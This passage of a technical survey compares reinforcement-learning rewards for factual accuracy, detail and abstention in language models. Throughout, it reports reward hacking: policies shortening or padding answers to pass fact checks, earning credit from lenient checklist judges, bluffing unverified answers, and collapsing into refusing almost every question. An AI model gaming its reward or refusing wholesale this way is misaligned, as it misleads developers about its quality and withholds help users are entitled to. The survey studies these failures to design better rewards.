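A real policy cannot reach this ideal, because it would have to identify which of its long answers contain errors. If it has never learned an actress's birth year, training on other biographies will not teach it that year. The policy can still pass more often by writing shorter answers, but whether this increases its reward depends on the strength of the penalty, β. Suppose very short answers raise the pass rate by 20 points and the average log-ratio between the new policy and the starting model to 100. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.1, less than the 0.2 gained from passing more often, so switching to short answers increases the reward.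 At β = 0.003, the penalty is 0.3, so keeping the longer answers gives a higher reward.

RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that training on a policy's own samples somewhat favours solutions close to the starting model, even without a penalty. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) argues that pass-or-fail rewards largely preserve the relative probabilities of rewarded answers. The collapse at β = 0.001 suggests that this tendency to stay close to the starting model is too weak to keep answers detailed.

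*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) cites an earlier result that a KL penalty fails to prevent reward hacking when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare answers score enormously higher than they deserve. The policy can then gain a lot of reward by drifting only slightly from the reference model. This problem should not arise with a precision score or a pass-or-fail reward, because neither can exceed 1.

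### One scheme for short and long answers

In a December 2025 study, Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty and trained Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B on a mixture of tasks that called for short and long answers. The short tasks were trivia questions and mathematics problems, a quarter of which had no solution. A correct short answer earned 1 point, an admission of ignorance 0.1, a wrong answer 0, and an unreadable answer −0.2.

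In one kind of long task, the policy answered questions about a long web text that it could read. In the other, it had to rely on its own knowledge, and only the checker saw the reference documents. Wang and colleagues built the second kind from trivia questions that MiMo had answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, so that the policy had something to learn.

A long answer earned 1 point if the documents supported every claim, and 0 otherwise. Bad formatting and a lack of information each lowered the reward by up to 0.2. The table shows the results on biographies from FActScore, on LongFact, and on FACTS Grounding, whose questions are about a supplied document. The claim counts are calculated from the average number of claims and the share that were correct.

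| Model and test | Answers without errors | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 5.0% → 44.2% | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 38.0% → 73.0% | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, FACTS Grounding | 47.1% → 79.4% | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 1.0% → 10.0% | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 32.0% → 51.5% | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |
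| MiMo-7B, FACTS Grounding | 35.0% → 79.4% | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |

On biographies, where most of its claims had been wrong before reinforcement learning, Qwen lost no correct claims on average. On LongFact, where about 90% had been correct, it lost six correct claims per answer while removing two wrong ones. The share of error-free answers makes the biography results look better than they are, because a refusal counts as error-free and Qwen refused about 30% of the biography requests.

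The short tasks improved as well. Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 33.7% to 45.4%, and its share of wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%. On the same questions, MiMo's wrong answers fell steeply in the first 40 of 140 training steps, while its accuracy rose mainly afterwards, which suggests that it learned caution first. On the harder SimpleQA, Qwen's share of wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but its accuracy also slipped from 2.7% to 1.8%. Scores on competition mathematics rose for MiMo and stayed level or fell slightly for Qwen.

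Wang and colleagues describe the shortening of long answers as reward hacking. Their penalty for answers with little detail was probably too small to prevent it. An answer with little detail that passes the fact-check 90% of the time earns an average reward of 0.7 after the full deduction of 0.2, while a detailed answer that passes half the time earns 0.5.

The researchers tried two stronger incentives. The first rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, but the number of claims hardly rose. They suspect the judge preferred the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. It lengthened answers but produced the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

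They also tested whether the checker should read the model's chain of thought. Checking every claim in it improved results on FACTS Grounding but worsened them on LongFact, possibly because the model made tentative guesses and later corrected them, but the checker still counted them as errors. In their main runs, the model instead wrote a short summary of its reasoning for the checker to verify. This took less computation and gave more balanced results.

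### Why an all-or-nothing reward resists padding

T. Chen and colleagues attribute the robustness of their reward to both judging the answer as a whole and scoring it pass or fail. To test this, they trained the policy with three other rewards.

| Reward | Verifier judges | Counts against the answer | Score | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | Each claim | Lack of support | Share of claims | Vaguer, less relevant |
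| VeriScore with a threshold | Each claim | Lack of support | 1 if half are supported | Lower quality |
| Contradictions only | Each claim | Contradiction | Share of claims | True but less relevant |
| Rating | Whole answer | Contradiction | 0 to 10 | Imitates styles the verifier favours |
| All-or-nothing | Whole answer | Contradiction | 0 or 1 | Quality kept |

No single feature is enough to preserve the quality of answers. The threshold reward was binary, the contradictions-only reward ignored gaps in the evidence, and the rating looked at the whole answer, yet all three lowered quality. The experiments did not test a reward that checks each claim separately and passes the answer only if none is contradicted. Without that test, we cannot tell whether judging the answer as a whole matters, or only the rule that one error fails the answer.

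The ablations fit the second possibility well. When a reward depends on the share of good claims, true statements can make up for false ones. An answer with ten supported claims out of 22 fails the threshold of one half, but adding two safe platitudes brings it to 12 out of 24, and it passes without any of its errors being corrected. X. Chen's precision-and-detail run raised its score in the same way. Under the all-or-nothing rule, true claims cannot make up for a contradicted one, so padding does not raise the reward.

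The rating-based run needs another explanation, since its verifier used the same evidence and also judged the answer as a whole. On a ten-point scale, ratings can differ slightly because of style, and GRPO can magnify these differences. It divides by the group's standard deviation, so eight answers whose ratings differ by a fraction of a point produce advantages as large as eight whose ratings differ greatly. With a pass-or-fail score, eight error-free answers get identical rewards and produce no update. Dividing by the standard deviation would also make the VeriScore baseline more sensitive to errors in its verdicts, though T. Chen and colleagues did not test GRPO without this step, which X. Chen's version omits.

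The drawback of ignoring small differences is that every answer in a group may fail, and the policy learns nothing from such a group either. If each answer has a 5% chance of passing, about two thirds of groups of eight will contain no pass. *SEVA* (2026) describes a verifier whose training nearly stalled under a pass-or-fail reward for this reason. T. Chen and colleagues did not build DPO pairs from their own reward because the answers to so many questions received identical scores.

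None of this prevents answers from getting shorter. A summary accompanying the later version of T. Chen's paper states that models cannot cheat the reward with vaguer or shorter answers, but the policy did so when the KL penalty was too weak. Wang's policies, trained with an all-or-nothing reward and no KL penalty, also learned to give short answers. In that study, replacing the all-or-nothing reward with the share of supported claims made little difference to accuracy. The evidence therefore suggests that the all-or-nothing reward removes the incentive to pad answers, while the KL penalty limits how far the policy can shorten them.

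## Keeping answers detailed and relevant

Precision is easier to measure than recall because the checker only has to look at the claims in the answer. Recall is the share of required facts that the answer includes, so measuring it requires a list of those facts, which nobody has for most questions. *LongRecall* (2025) proposes a way to compare answers with reference facts, but still describes completeness in fully open-ended answers as an unsolved problem.

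Rewards use indirect measures of detail and relevance. Length and the number of supported claims both rise when a model adds trivia. A fixed target of K claims assumes that every question needs the same amount of detail. If K is 30, a complete answer with ten facts has a recall of one third, and the model can raise it only by padding. X. Chen and colleagues rejected this measure as semi-arbitrary and counted supported claims instead. A judge's overall preference takes relevance into account but doesn't show which facts are missing.

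Judges also overlook omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a model judge scored 0.811 at distinguishing clinical texts with a wrong statement from correct ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.575 at detecting omissions in a different set of texts.

### Measuring what is missing

Recall can be measured by comparing an answer with a set of documents instead of with everything true. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, tested three ways of doing this. The most elaborate splits the answer and the documents into statements and determines which statements imply which others. The second turns the documents into questions and compares the answers found in each text. The third and simplest prompts a model with all the texts at once to identify what the answer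 is missing. The simplest method did best when the researchers checked 50 outputs of each by hand: 48%, 66% and 88% were fully correct, respectively. The methods also produce different scores. Answers from gpt-oss-120b covered 71% of the relevant content according to the question-based method and 83% according to the simplest one, probably because the question-based method divides the documents into more facts.

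Documents also contain facts that a good answer can leave out. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, have a model rate each fact's relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. They combine the ratings into a weight w<sub>k</sub> and calculate

$$\text{weighted recall}=\frac{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{covered}} w_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Suppose the facts about Leon Wildes are his profession (weight 1), his defence of John Lennon (weight 1) and his year of birth (weight 0.25). An answer that omits his defence of Lennon scores 0.56, and one that omits his year of birth scores 0.89. Without weights, both would score 0.67.

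Longer answers were not reliably more complete in tests. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and covered 44.4% of the reference facts. GPT-4o-mini covered 42.6% with about 38 claims, and its precision was ten points higher. Models also covered a larger share of the few most important facts than of the full set.

### A checklist for each question

The same idea can serve as a training reward. *From Refuse to Richness* uses a rubric for each question, which is a checklist of required and optional points. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each draft a rubric from the question and, where available, a reference document. A third model, GPT-OSS-120B, merges the drafts, removes duplicates and keeps at most 25 points. A point is required if either draft marks it so.

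If an answer covers r<sub>c</sub> of r<sub>t</sub> required points and o<sub>c</sub> of o<sub>t</sub> optional ones, its coverage is

$$C=\begin{cases}0.8\,\dfrac{r_c}{r_t} & \text{if } r_c<r_t,\\[6pt]0.8+0.2\,\dfrac{o_c}{o_t} & \text{if } r_c=r_t.\end{cases}$$

If a question has four required and five optional points, an answer that covers three required points and all the optional ones scores 0.6, while one that covers all four required points and two optional ones scores 0.88. Optional details therefore cannot make up for a missing required point. Filler claims do not raise the score. Amatya and colleagues found such claims in answers from every long-answer method they tested.

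The experiments compare five rewards. The first is G, which is 1 if every factual sentence is grounded and 0 otherwise. A sentence is grounded if the supplied document supports it or, when there is no document, if general knowledge does. The second is G plus X. Chen's bonuses for detail and relevance. The third is 0.5G + 0.5C. The fourth, the mixed reward, is 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W, where W is the relevance term from X. Chen's reward. The fifth is C alone.

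Each reward was used to train Qwen3-4B and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. Half of the 4,000 training prompts came with documents, and the other half came from WildChat without any. The first three columns of results are averages over FACTS Grounding, LongFact, and biographies written with and without documents. The last two columns show results for skills outside the training set. One is for CL-bench, where each task has its own checklist, and the other is for creative writing, where a judge compares each text with one from the same comparison model.

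| Reward | Fully grounded answers | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative-writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B**, untrained | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Grounding only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Grounding, detail, relevance | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| Grounding, checklist | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| Mixed | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |
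| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |
| **DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B**, untrained | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| Grounding only | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Grounding, detail, relevance | 49.6% | 0.223 | 8.9 | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Grounding, checklist | 49.9% | 0.457 | 17.3 | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Mixed | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| Checklist only | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 | 9.2% | 5.6% |

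On Qwen, the grounding-only reward nearly doubled the share of fully grounded answers, but it cut coverage by more than a quarter and halved the creative-writing win rate. The checklist-only reward lowered grounding but raised coverage and the creative-writing win rate. The bonuses for detail and relevance made Qwen's answers longer than before training, but those answers covered less of the checklist. The mixed reward was the only one that improved grounding, coverage, CL-bench and creative writing on both models.

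On the DeepSeek model, the mixed reward is not clearly the best choice for factual questions. Grounding plus checklist gave almost the same coverage and 11.7 points more fully grounded answers. Its main weakness was creative writing. (The results for single tests suggest that the paper swapped the first two trained DeepSeek rows, but they are similar enough that this hardly matters.)

Grounding and coverage appear to conflict partly because the grounding measure is all-or-nothing, so longer answers fail it more often. After grounding-only training, Qwen's answers on FACTS Grounding averaged 4.6 factual sentences, and one of the two judges rated 85.5% of the answers fully grounded. After mixed training, the answers averaged 15.5 factual sentences, and the same judge rated 60.8% fully grounded. If every sentence had the same independent chance of being supported, that chance would be about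 97% in both cases, up from 92% in the untrained model. This rough estimate suggests that the grounding-only model scores higher on this test mostly because it writes less.

Biographies written without documents also exaggerate the fall in Qwen's average coverage. Coverage on them dropped from about 0.39 to 0.04 under all five rewards, including the one based only on coverage. The paper attributes the poor results on this test to gaps in the model's knowledge, but that does not explain why the untrained model did so much better. Without these biographies, grounding-only training lowers average coverage from 0.48 to 0.43, and mixed training raises it to 0.65. Excluding them does not change the damage to creative writing and CL-bench.

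The mixed reward still leaves a gap in the incentives. Suppose a checklist has ten required points and a new sentence would cover one more. The sentence adds 0.4 × 0.8/10 = 0.032 to the reward if the judge counts the point as covered whether or not the sentence is true. If the answer is otherwise fully grounded with probability q, and the sentence is grounded with probability p, adding it costs 0.5q(1 − p) on average. It pays when

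$$p>1-\frac{0.064}{q}.$$

At q = 0.8, the sentence must be at least 92% likely to be grounded, but at q = 0.27 a 76% chance is enough. Once an answer contains an error, G is 0 and further errors don't lower it. A grounding term that counted errors would still give the model some reason to avoid errors in the rest of the answer.

### The conflict with all-or-nothing results

These results seem to contradict those of T. Chen and colleagues, who used the same Qwen3-4B model. Their all-or-nothing reward left the number of correct claims in biographies almost unchanged. It also did little damage to skills outside the training set. Across ten general benchmarks, average scores went from 61.6 to 62.2 for Qwen3-8B and from 58.7 to 58.2 for Qwen3-4B.

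The two rewards treat unsupported claims differently. T. Chen's verifier checks only for contradictions. Under its instructions, omitting information is not an error and additional information may pass. The judge in *From Refuse to Richness* must also fail sentences for which it finds no clear support. Under this stricter rule, a model has to drop true details that the document leaves out, as well as false ones.

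The KL penalty probably matters too, since T. Chen's policy collapsed into short answers when the penalty was too weak. *From Refuse to Richness* lists no KL coefficient among its training settings, and its learning rate was three times as high. In early grounding-only runs with the DeepSeek model, answers shrank within a few steps, so the researchers added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. This length penalty prevents one-line answers but doesn't reward the model for writing full ones.

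The prompts also differ. T. Chen and colleagues trained only on WildChat questions that call for verifiable facts, and gave the policy no documents. With a document, a policy can pass a strict check by restating a few safe sentences from it. This may be why grounding-only training reduced Qwen's coverage from 0.60 to 0.43 on FACTS Grounding but hardly changed it on LongFact, where the policy has no document.

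Finally, neither study ran the other's tests. An answer can keep the same number of correct claims but lose important ones, and T. Chen and colleagues had no checklist to detect this. Their benchmarks also included no separate test of creative writing. Their rule for stopping a run early probably explains little, because the all-or-nothing runs seem to have lasted the usual number of steps.

An experiment could settle the question by varying the failure rule and the KL penalty separately and measuring coverage. Until then, the most plausible reading is that an all-or-nothing reward can preserve detail if it tolerates unverified claims and a KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. A strict version that doesn't tolerate unverified claims needs a separate reward for coverage.

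### How models exploit checklists

A checklist can only reward what its writers thought to list, and most checklists cover what an answer should include much more than what it should avoid. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using the weighted share of satisfied checklist points as the reward. They then compared the judge used in training with a panel of three stronger models.

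With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Early in the medical run, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the policy's newly earned points, and by the end it rejected 65%. GPT-4o-mini typically gave credit for half of a two-part requirement, for content the answer only implied, or for a passage on the right topic that didn't make the required point. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

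A better judge solved only part of the problem. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, in this study, judges with the checklist preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the checklist weight was for content that an answer should include. Under such a reward, adding a sentence may raise the score and will rarely lower it, much as in the checklist-only runs above.

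*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related problem called vacuous credit, in which a judge gives credit for an empty assurance or generic safety advice in place of the required content. Removing that credit from a single item can turn an answer's GRPO advantage from positive to negative. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reduces the benefit of using templates by scoring each group of answers on a random part of the checklist.

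### Rewarding informative answers from web pages

A checklist-only reward can work better when the checklist comes from the same documents the model writes from. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained models that answer questions using retrieved web pages, both during training and afterwards. They took 10,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of Reddit requests for simple explanations, and discarded the human answers. For each question, a model extracted key points, called nuggets, from each page separately and merged them into one checklist. The basic reward s is the share of nuggets that the answer covers.

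To discourage long answers, the method, RioRAG, reduces the reward once the length l exceeds a threshold l<sub>0</sub>:

$$r=s\,\exp\!\left[-k\left(\frac{l-l_0}{\tau}\right)^{m}\right],$$

where k, τ and m control how quickly the reward falls. Only the final answer counts towards the length, so the model can reason for as long as it likes. The KL coefficient is 0.04, more than ten times as large as T. Chen's.

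| Training | LongFact, fact recall | RAGChecker, hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 37.0% |
| DPO | 62.8% | 27.8% |
| RioRAG | 72.8% | 20.9% |
| RioRAG without the length penalty | 56.2% | – |
| RioRAG with a general judge's score as reward | 54.7% | – |

In RAGChecker, a set of questions from ten existing datasets, a claim counts as hallucinated if it is wrong and none of the retrieved pages supports it. Such claims became less common even though the reward doesn't penalize them. This is probably because the policy can read the pages the checklist is based on, so the easiest way to cover a nugget is to repeat information from a page, whereas a model answering from memory may have to guess.

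Without the length penalty, answers grew longer while the reward barely changed, and recall on LongFact was 16.6 points lower. Extracting nuggets page by page mattered even more, since building the checklist from whole pages reduced recall to 37.0%. However, Wang and colleagues do not reward coherence or readability. An error on the web pages can also end up on the checklist, and the policy then earns a point for repeating it.

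### Who should set the balance

Every reward in this section sets a fixed trade-off between making errors and leaving out information. X. Chen and colleagues let developers choose between their more precise and more detailed models according to preference, but the right choice also depends on the question.

If someone asks what to do after taking too much paracetamol, a wrong dose threshold could be dangerous, but so could failing to mention that serious liver damage can develop while the person still feels well. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which tested models on medical consultations, omissions made up most of the severe errors. A hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing, and so never gave wrong advice, risked severe harm in 37% of cases. *IatroBench* (2026) also found more harm from omissions than from wrong advice in all six models it tested. GPT-5.2's average harm score was 1.13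 for omissions and 0.09 for wrong advice. Claude Opus, one of the six models tested, assigned these scores.

If a traveller asks what there is to see at the Pech Merle cave, leaving out who discovered it does no harm, and twenty extra facts would mostly be a nuisance. A short answer without invented details is better than a complete one with a few errors.

A single weight on detail cannot suit both the medical question and the one about the cave. Separate checklists help, because the medical checklist can require urgent advice while the cave checklist stays short. But in *From Refuse to Richness*, language models select the required points, and the same weights apply to every question. For medical questions, clinicians should write or approve the required points, including statements that an answer must avoid. For casual questions, the user can best judge how much detail is enough, so training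 should include requests for both brief and thorough answers, with checklists to match.

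## Hedging, admitting ignorance and refusing

A policy that is uncertain about a detail can state it, leave it out, hedge, or abstain. A hedge such as "probably" includes the detail but marks it as uncertain, while an abstention openly withholds it. Both can help a reader more than leaving the detail out without comment, but most factuality rewards give little or no credit for either.

### One doubtful fact in four versions

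Suppose a biography of Yo-Yo Ma contains nine correct claims, and the policy's most likely answer for his birth year is 1951, which is wrong. The table shows how three rewards would score four versions of the biography if the checker ignores hedges and extracts no claim from an admission of ignorance. The reward in the last column adds one point for each true claim and subtracts 1.5 for each false one.

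| Version | Precision | All-or-nothing | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ma was born in 1951" | 0.90 | 0 | 7.5 |
| "Ma was probably born in 1951" | 0.90 | 0 | 7.5 |
| No year of birth | 1.00 | 1 | 9 |
| "I don't know when Ma was born" | 1.00 | 1 | 9 |

Hedging the year doesn't change the score, whether the year is right or wrong. The correct year would bring the biography to ten supported claims out of ten whether it was written as "1955" or "probably 1955". Leaving the year out scores the same as admitting ignorance, although readers learn that something is missing only if the model admits it. An extractor might also turn the admission into the claim that Ma's year of birth is unknown, which an encyclopedia would contradict.

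Hedges tend to get lost because claims are extracted as short statements about the world, while "probably" describes the model's belief. Even if the extractor keeps the word, the verifier still has to choose between "supported" and "unsupported". A document that confirms a date doesn't show how sure the model should have been of it. Judging whether the model hedges aptly requires checking many claims marked "probably" to see whether most of them, but not nearly all, are true.

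Ignoring hedges also prevents the policy from avoiding penalties by putting "probably" in front of every doubtful claim. But a reward that ignores hedges gives the policy no reason to use them well, and a general judge in the same reward may discourage them, since the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested preferred wrong answers without an admission of uncertainty.

### When answering pays

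The threshold for answering a short question is the same as for adding a claim to a long answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% when c = 1 and 90% when c = 9.

Ordinary tests set c to 0. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a better expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who tune models to do well on such tests thereby reward guessing. They propose adding a confidence target to the instructions of widely used tests, including programming tests such as SWE-bench, and penalising errors to match. Stating the target matters because the right decision depends on it, and students, too, would find an unspecified penalty unfair. (The paper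 pairs a target of 75% with a penalty of 2, which looks like a slip, since the formula gives 3.)

Training rewards use various scales. If a right answer earns R, abstaining A and a wrong answer W, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right, p, exceeds (A − W)/(R − W). This threshold allows a direct comparison of the scales. The table includes two methods that this report has not yet described. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, TruthRL uses a penalty of 1. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) rewards abstaining directly.

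| Reward | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues, short questions | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| T. Chen and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |

Each of these rewards sets one threshold for all questions and all users. Someone who wants a different threshold needs another training run. A method called Reinforced Hesitation, for example, trains a separate model for each penalty.

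### Rewards that pay for "I don't know"

KnowRL trains reasoning models on short questions. The model earns points for its answer, gains or loses 1 point for formatting, and earns up to 1 point for the share of claims in its chain of thought that a knowledge base supports. On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 still got only five right, but its wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% as its refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%.

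The reward for abstaining seems to account for most of the reduction in errors. When Ren and colleagues scored a refusal −1, the same as a wrong answer, refusals rose early in training but fell as the policy returned to guessing, and 78.7% of its answers ended up wrong. When they instead removed the check on the chain of thought, the error rate on SimpleQA was 60.7%, only three points higher than with the full reward. On a Chinese version of the test, removing the check lowered the error rate from 58.3% to 41.0%, because the policy refused more often.

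But SimpleQA is a poor test of whether a model knows when to abstain, because a model that can answer only about 2% of the questions gives up very few right answers by refusing them all. T. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on PopQA and GPQA, where it could answer a larger share of the questions. PopQA consists of short questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure, and GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They instructed the model to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. The shares of right answers, and of abstentions before training, are calculated from the published rates.

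| Test | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% | 22.3% |
| PopQA, after | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% | 40.2% |
| GPQA, before training | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 49.4% |
| GPQA, after | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% | 60.9% |

The policy abstained more often on questions it would have got wrong, whereas random abstention would have left its accuracy on the questions it answered unchanged. On PopQA, its wrong answers fell by 44.4 points and its right answers by 2.4. On GPQA, they fell by 21.7 and 4.6. The policy showed this pattern after training on WildChat prompts, where it learned to avoid errors in long answers. But it still guessed a lot, and fewer than half of its attempts on PopQA were right. If a right answer earned one point and an error lost one, its average attempt there would lose points.

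T. Chen's reward alone would not produce this balance. It gives abstaining the same score as a right answer, so a policy that maximised it would abstain whenever it was less than certain. T. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to the KL penalty, which favours small changes. Qwen3 could already express uncertainty, so the policy could increase its reward by keeping the answers it was confident in and replacing doubtful ones with "I don't know".

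### Collapse into refusal

Without such a restraint, training can end in refusal of almost everything. Amatya and colleagues trained models with KnowRL's reward under several settings, and in four runs the model refused between 97% and 100% of questions by the final fifth of training. These runs either used the released code's learning rate, which is ten times the paper's, or skipped the initial fine-tuning on worked examples. In another run, which included the fine-tuning and used the lower learning rate, the refusal rate stayed near 0.2%.

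The same reward therefore led to both extremes. GRPO compares answers within a group, so it can favour refusal over answering only if the group contains both. In the run that rarely refused, the policy probably produced too few refusals for training to reinforce. In the other runs, refusals were common enough to be reinforced. They scored above the group average, so each update made them more common.

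A November 2026 paper analyses this process more generally. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study rewards that pay for one kind of answer without checking it. In one of their experiments, a model has to judge whether a computer program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a test can confirm, or it can answer "correct", which the reward pays for without a test. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b points. An honest attempt earns r points with probability p, the rate at which the model finds a valid failing input. In a group that contains both kinds of answer, the kind with the higher average reward gets a positive advantage in expectation, so honesty should survive if

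$$\frac{p\,r}{b}>1 .$$

The prediction uses the value of p from before reinforcement learning. It held for two models with about three to four billion parameters. When the ratio was 0.95, both models called at least 97% of buggy programs correct after training. When it was 2, they still identified 74% and 66% of the buggy programs. But more reward for honesty was not always better. At a ratio of 3, the models called only about half of the correct programs correct, because the training signal from buggy programs also affected how they judged correct ones.

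When wrong answers carry a penalty c, "I don't know" replaces the bluff as the answer with a certain payoff. Adding c to every score doesn't change the comparisons within a group, and it makes the scores c for abstaining, 1 + c for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The condition then becomes p(1 + c)/c > 1, which is the confidence threshold again, except that p is now the model's average accuracy. The formula therefore predicts whether the policy as a whole will keep answering.

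Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on grade-school mathematics with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which got 70.1% of its answers right before training. At that accuracy, the critical penalty is 2.34.

| Penalty c | Accuracy needed | Abstention after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | At least 99% (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model refused even problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At the lower penalties, it still answered most problems where its accuracy was below the threshold. The penalty thus pushed the model towards answering or refusing across the board more than it taught the model to decide question by question.

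The run with a penalty of 2.93 began below the required accuracy but did not collapse. The model's accuracy rose past 75% within 40 steps, before refusals had replaced its answers. In related experiments on logic puzzles, runs just below the threshold could recover only when the reward depended on whether the model's attempts were correct. When the reward for attempts was random but had the same average, all nine runs below the threshold collapsed.

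This remedy should work less well for factual questions, because practice can improve a model's arithmetic but cannot supply a birth year that the model never learned. When T. Chen and colleagues required an answer to every PopQA question, accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% afterwards. A policy can still raise its accuracy by choosing which questions to answer, but it has to learn to do this before refusals dominate. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with a generous reward for attempts and reducing it once the model's success rate is high enough. For factual questions, this would mean starting with a small penalty for errors and raising it to a level that suits what the model knows.

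The analysis also applies to rewards that penalize only contradictions. Under such a reward, a model can bluff by inventing details that no document mentions and nearly always avoid a penalty, whereas it avoids one for a checkable claim only if the claim is true.

### Stating degrees of doubt

Abstaining is crude in a long answer, where the policy's confidence may be high for the birthplace, fairly high for the school and low for the year. In 2024, Band and colleagues introduced the aim of linguistic calibration for such answers, meaning that the hedges in a text should allow a reader to make well-calibrated forecasts about the questions it addresses.

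To reward degrees of doubt, a developer can score the confidence that the model states. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* derives such a reward by averaging over all thresholds. The model gives an answer and a confidence p, and the answer counts at threshold t only if p is at least t. A right answer then earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. Averaging over every t between 0 and 1, and doubling the result, gives

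$$R=2pv-p^2=v-(p-v)^2,$$

where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. If the answer's true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is highest at p = q, so the model does best by stating its real confidence.

This reward would score the first two versions of Ma's birth year differently. If an unhedged statement counts as 100% confidence and "probably" as 70%, then "1951" scores −1 and "probably 1951" scores −0.49. The correct year would score 1 without the hedge and 0.91 with it. For a long answer, however, the formula would also need a penalty for each claim. A claim with probability q of being true, honestly stated, scores q² on average. This is never negative, so a hundred guesses honestly marked "10% likely" would score as much on average as one certain fact.

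Liu and Wang found that rewarding accuracy and calibration together made models overconfident, because a policy that is getting more accurate can raise its reward by giving every claim high confidence. Their method, CURE, therefore trains accuracy and calibration separately. After a chain of thought, the policy lists its claims and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. It first learns this format from examples in which another model has corrected the confidence values using VeriScore's verdicts. A round of GRPO then teaches it to write relevant, checkable claims that match its reasoning.

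The next stage uses DPO to train calibration. Both answers in a pair contain the same claims, but in the preferred answer a model has revised the stated confidence and the reasoning behind it to fit the verdicts. The last stage uses GRPO with the points-per-claim reward described earlier to improve the claims, and excludes the words that express confidence from the update. When the model is in use, a program removes claims below a chosen confidence, and the final answer shows the confidence of the rest.

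The table gives results for each stage of the method. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so lower is better. Ranking is the chance that a true claim has a higher confidence than a false one, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Stage | Precision, LongFact | Precision, biographies | Calibration error, biographies | Ranking, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
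| Original model | 74.5% | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.691 |
| X. Chen's method, for comparison | 79.4% | 47.1% | – | – |
| After imitation | 85.1% | 51.5% | 0.361 | 0.620 |
| After the first GRPO stage | 83.7% | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.618 |
| After calibration | 89.8% | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.688 |
| After the last stage | 90.2% | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 |

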